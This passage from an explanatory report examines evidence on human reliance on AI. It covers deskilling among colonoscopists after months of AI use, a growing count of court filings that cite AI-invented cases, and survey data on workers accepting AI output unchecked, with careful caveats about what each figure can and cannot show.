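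Missing outcomes also limit the child-welfare evidence. After the county introduced the tool, it opened a new case for 21% of the families it investigated, up from 18%, so screeners may have become better at choosing which calls to investigate. But when they closed a call, no social worker visited, and the data do not show which of those children were in danger.

### Detecting growths without AI after months of using it

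People who rely on a system every day could lose the skill they need to overrule it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by detecting possible growths in the video.

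Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the research covered September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used AI for only a few months. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors still did without AI with those done before it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be slight or very serious. In a model that included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network.

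If AI caused the fall, the effect differs from the over-reliance measured in experiments, because the doctors had no prediction on the screen to follow. They may have become less attentive or got used to waiting for a prompt, but the study does not show which.

The before-and-after comparison also cannot show that AI was responsible for the change, because it reflects everything else that changed over the same months, including the doctors' workload and the patients they saw. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal that doctors who use these systems learn from them. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors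 to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent legal cases that sound real. In 2023, a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases made up by ChatGPT. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, decided to compile a public database of such incidents, and by 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 of them (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

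Professionals make the same mistake. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge in that case as having used fabricated material. These are examples of automation bias in the narrow sense, since anyone with access to a legal database could have looked up the citations.

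We can't calculate a failure rate from this count because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written research. The 2,334 failures would be about 1.2% of 200,000 such filings, or about 0.01% of 20 million.

The number of failures is also uncertain. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A case does not appear if nobody checks the citation, or if the opposing lawyer spots the problem but the judge never mentions it. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has looser rules and includes suspected and disputed incidents. Lee classes 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that this does not show which group makes more errors. To compare the groups, we would need to know how often each uses AI.

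Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, and largely credits better AI models for the decline. It could also be that lawyers are more careful or that judges no longer bother to write about the problem. The latest figures may also be incomplete, since Charlotin has presumably found some older cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 in late December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total.

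Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, but still considers it significant. Both could be right, since a rare error can seriously harm the people in a case.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, gave false information 17–33% of the time on a fixed set of questions. These figures don't measure how often lawyers believed the false information.

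### What workers say about checking

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

More than half of the people in the same survey were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The two groups differ, since many respondents did not use AI at work, but the figures fit the experiments in which people doubted a system and followed it anyway. Skitka's students, for instance, underestimated their computer aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

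The 66% is self-reported and does not measure over-reliance. It does not show how often people skipped the check, or whether the output they accepted was wrong. Someone who accepts a suggested email subject line without checking it has behaved sensibly, but could give the same answer as a lawyer who files a brief without reading it. Some people may not want to admit to carelessness, and others may count a quick glance as an evaluation. The 56% has a further problem, because people can report only the mistakes they found, and those who never check will find the fewest.
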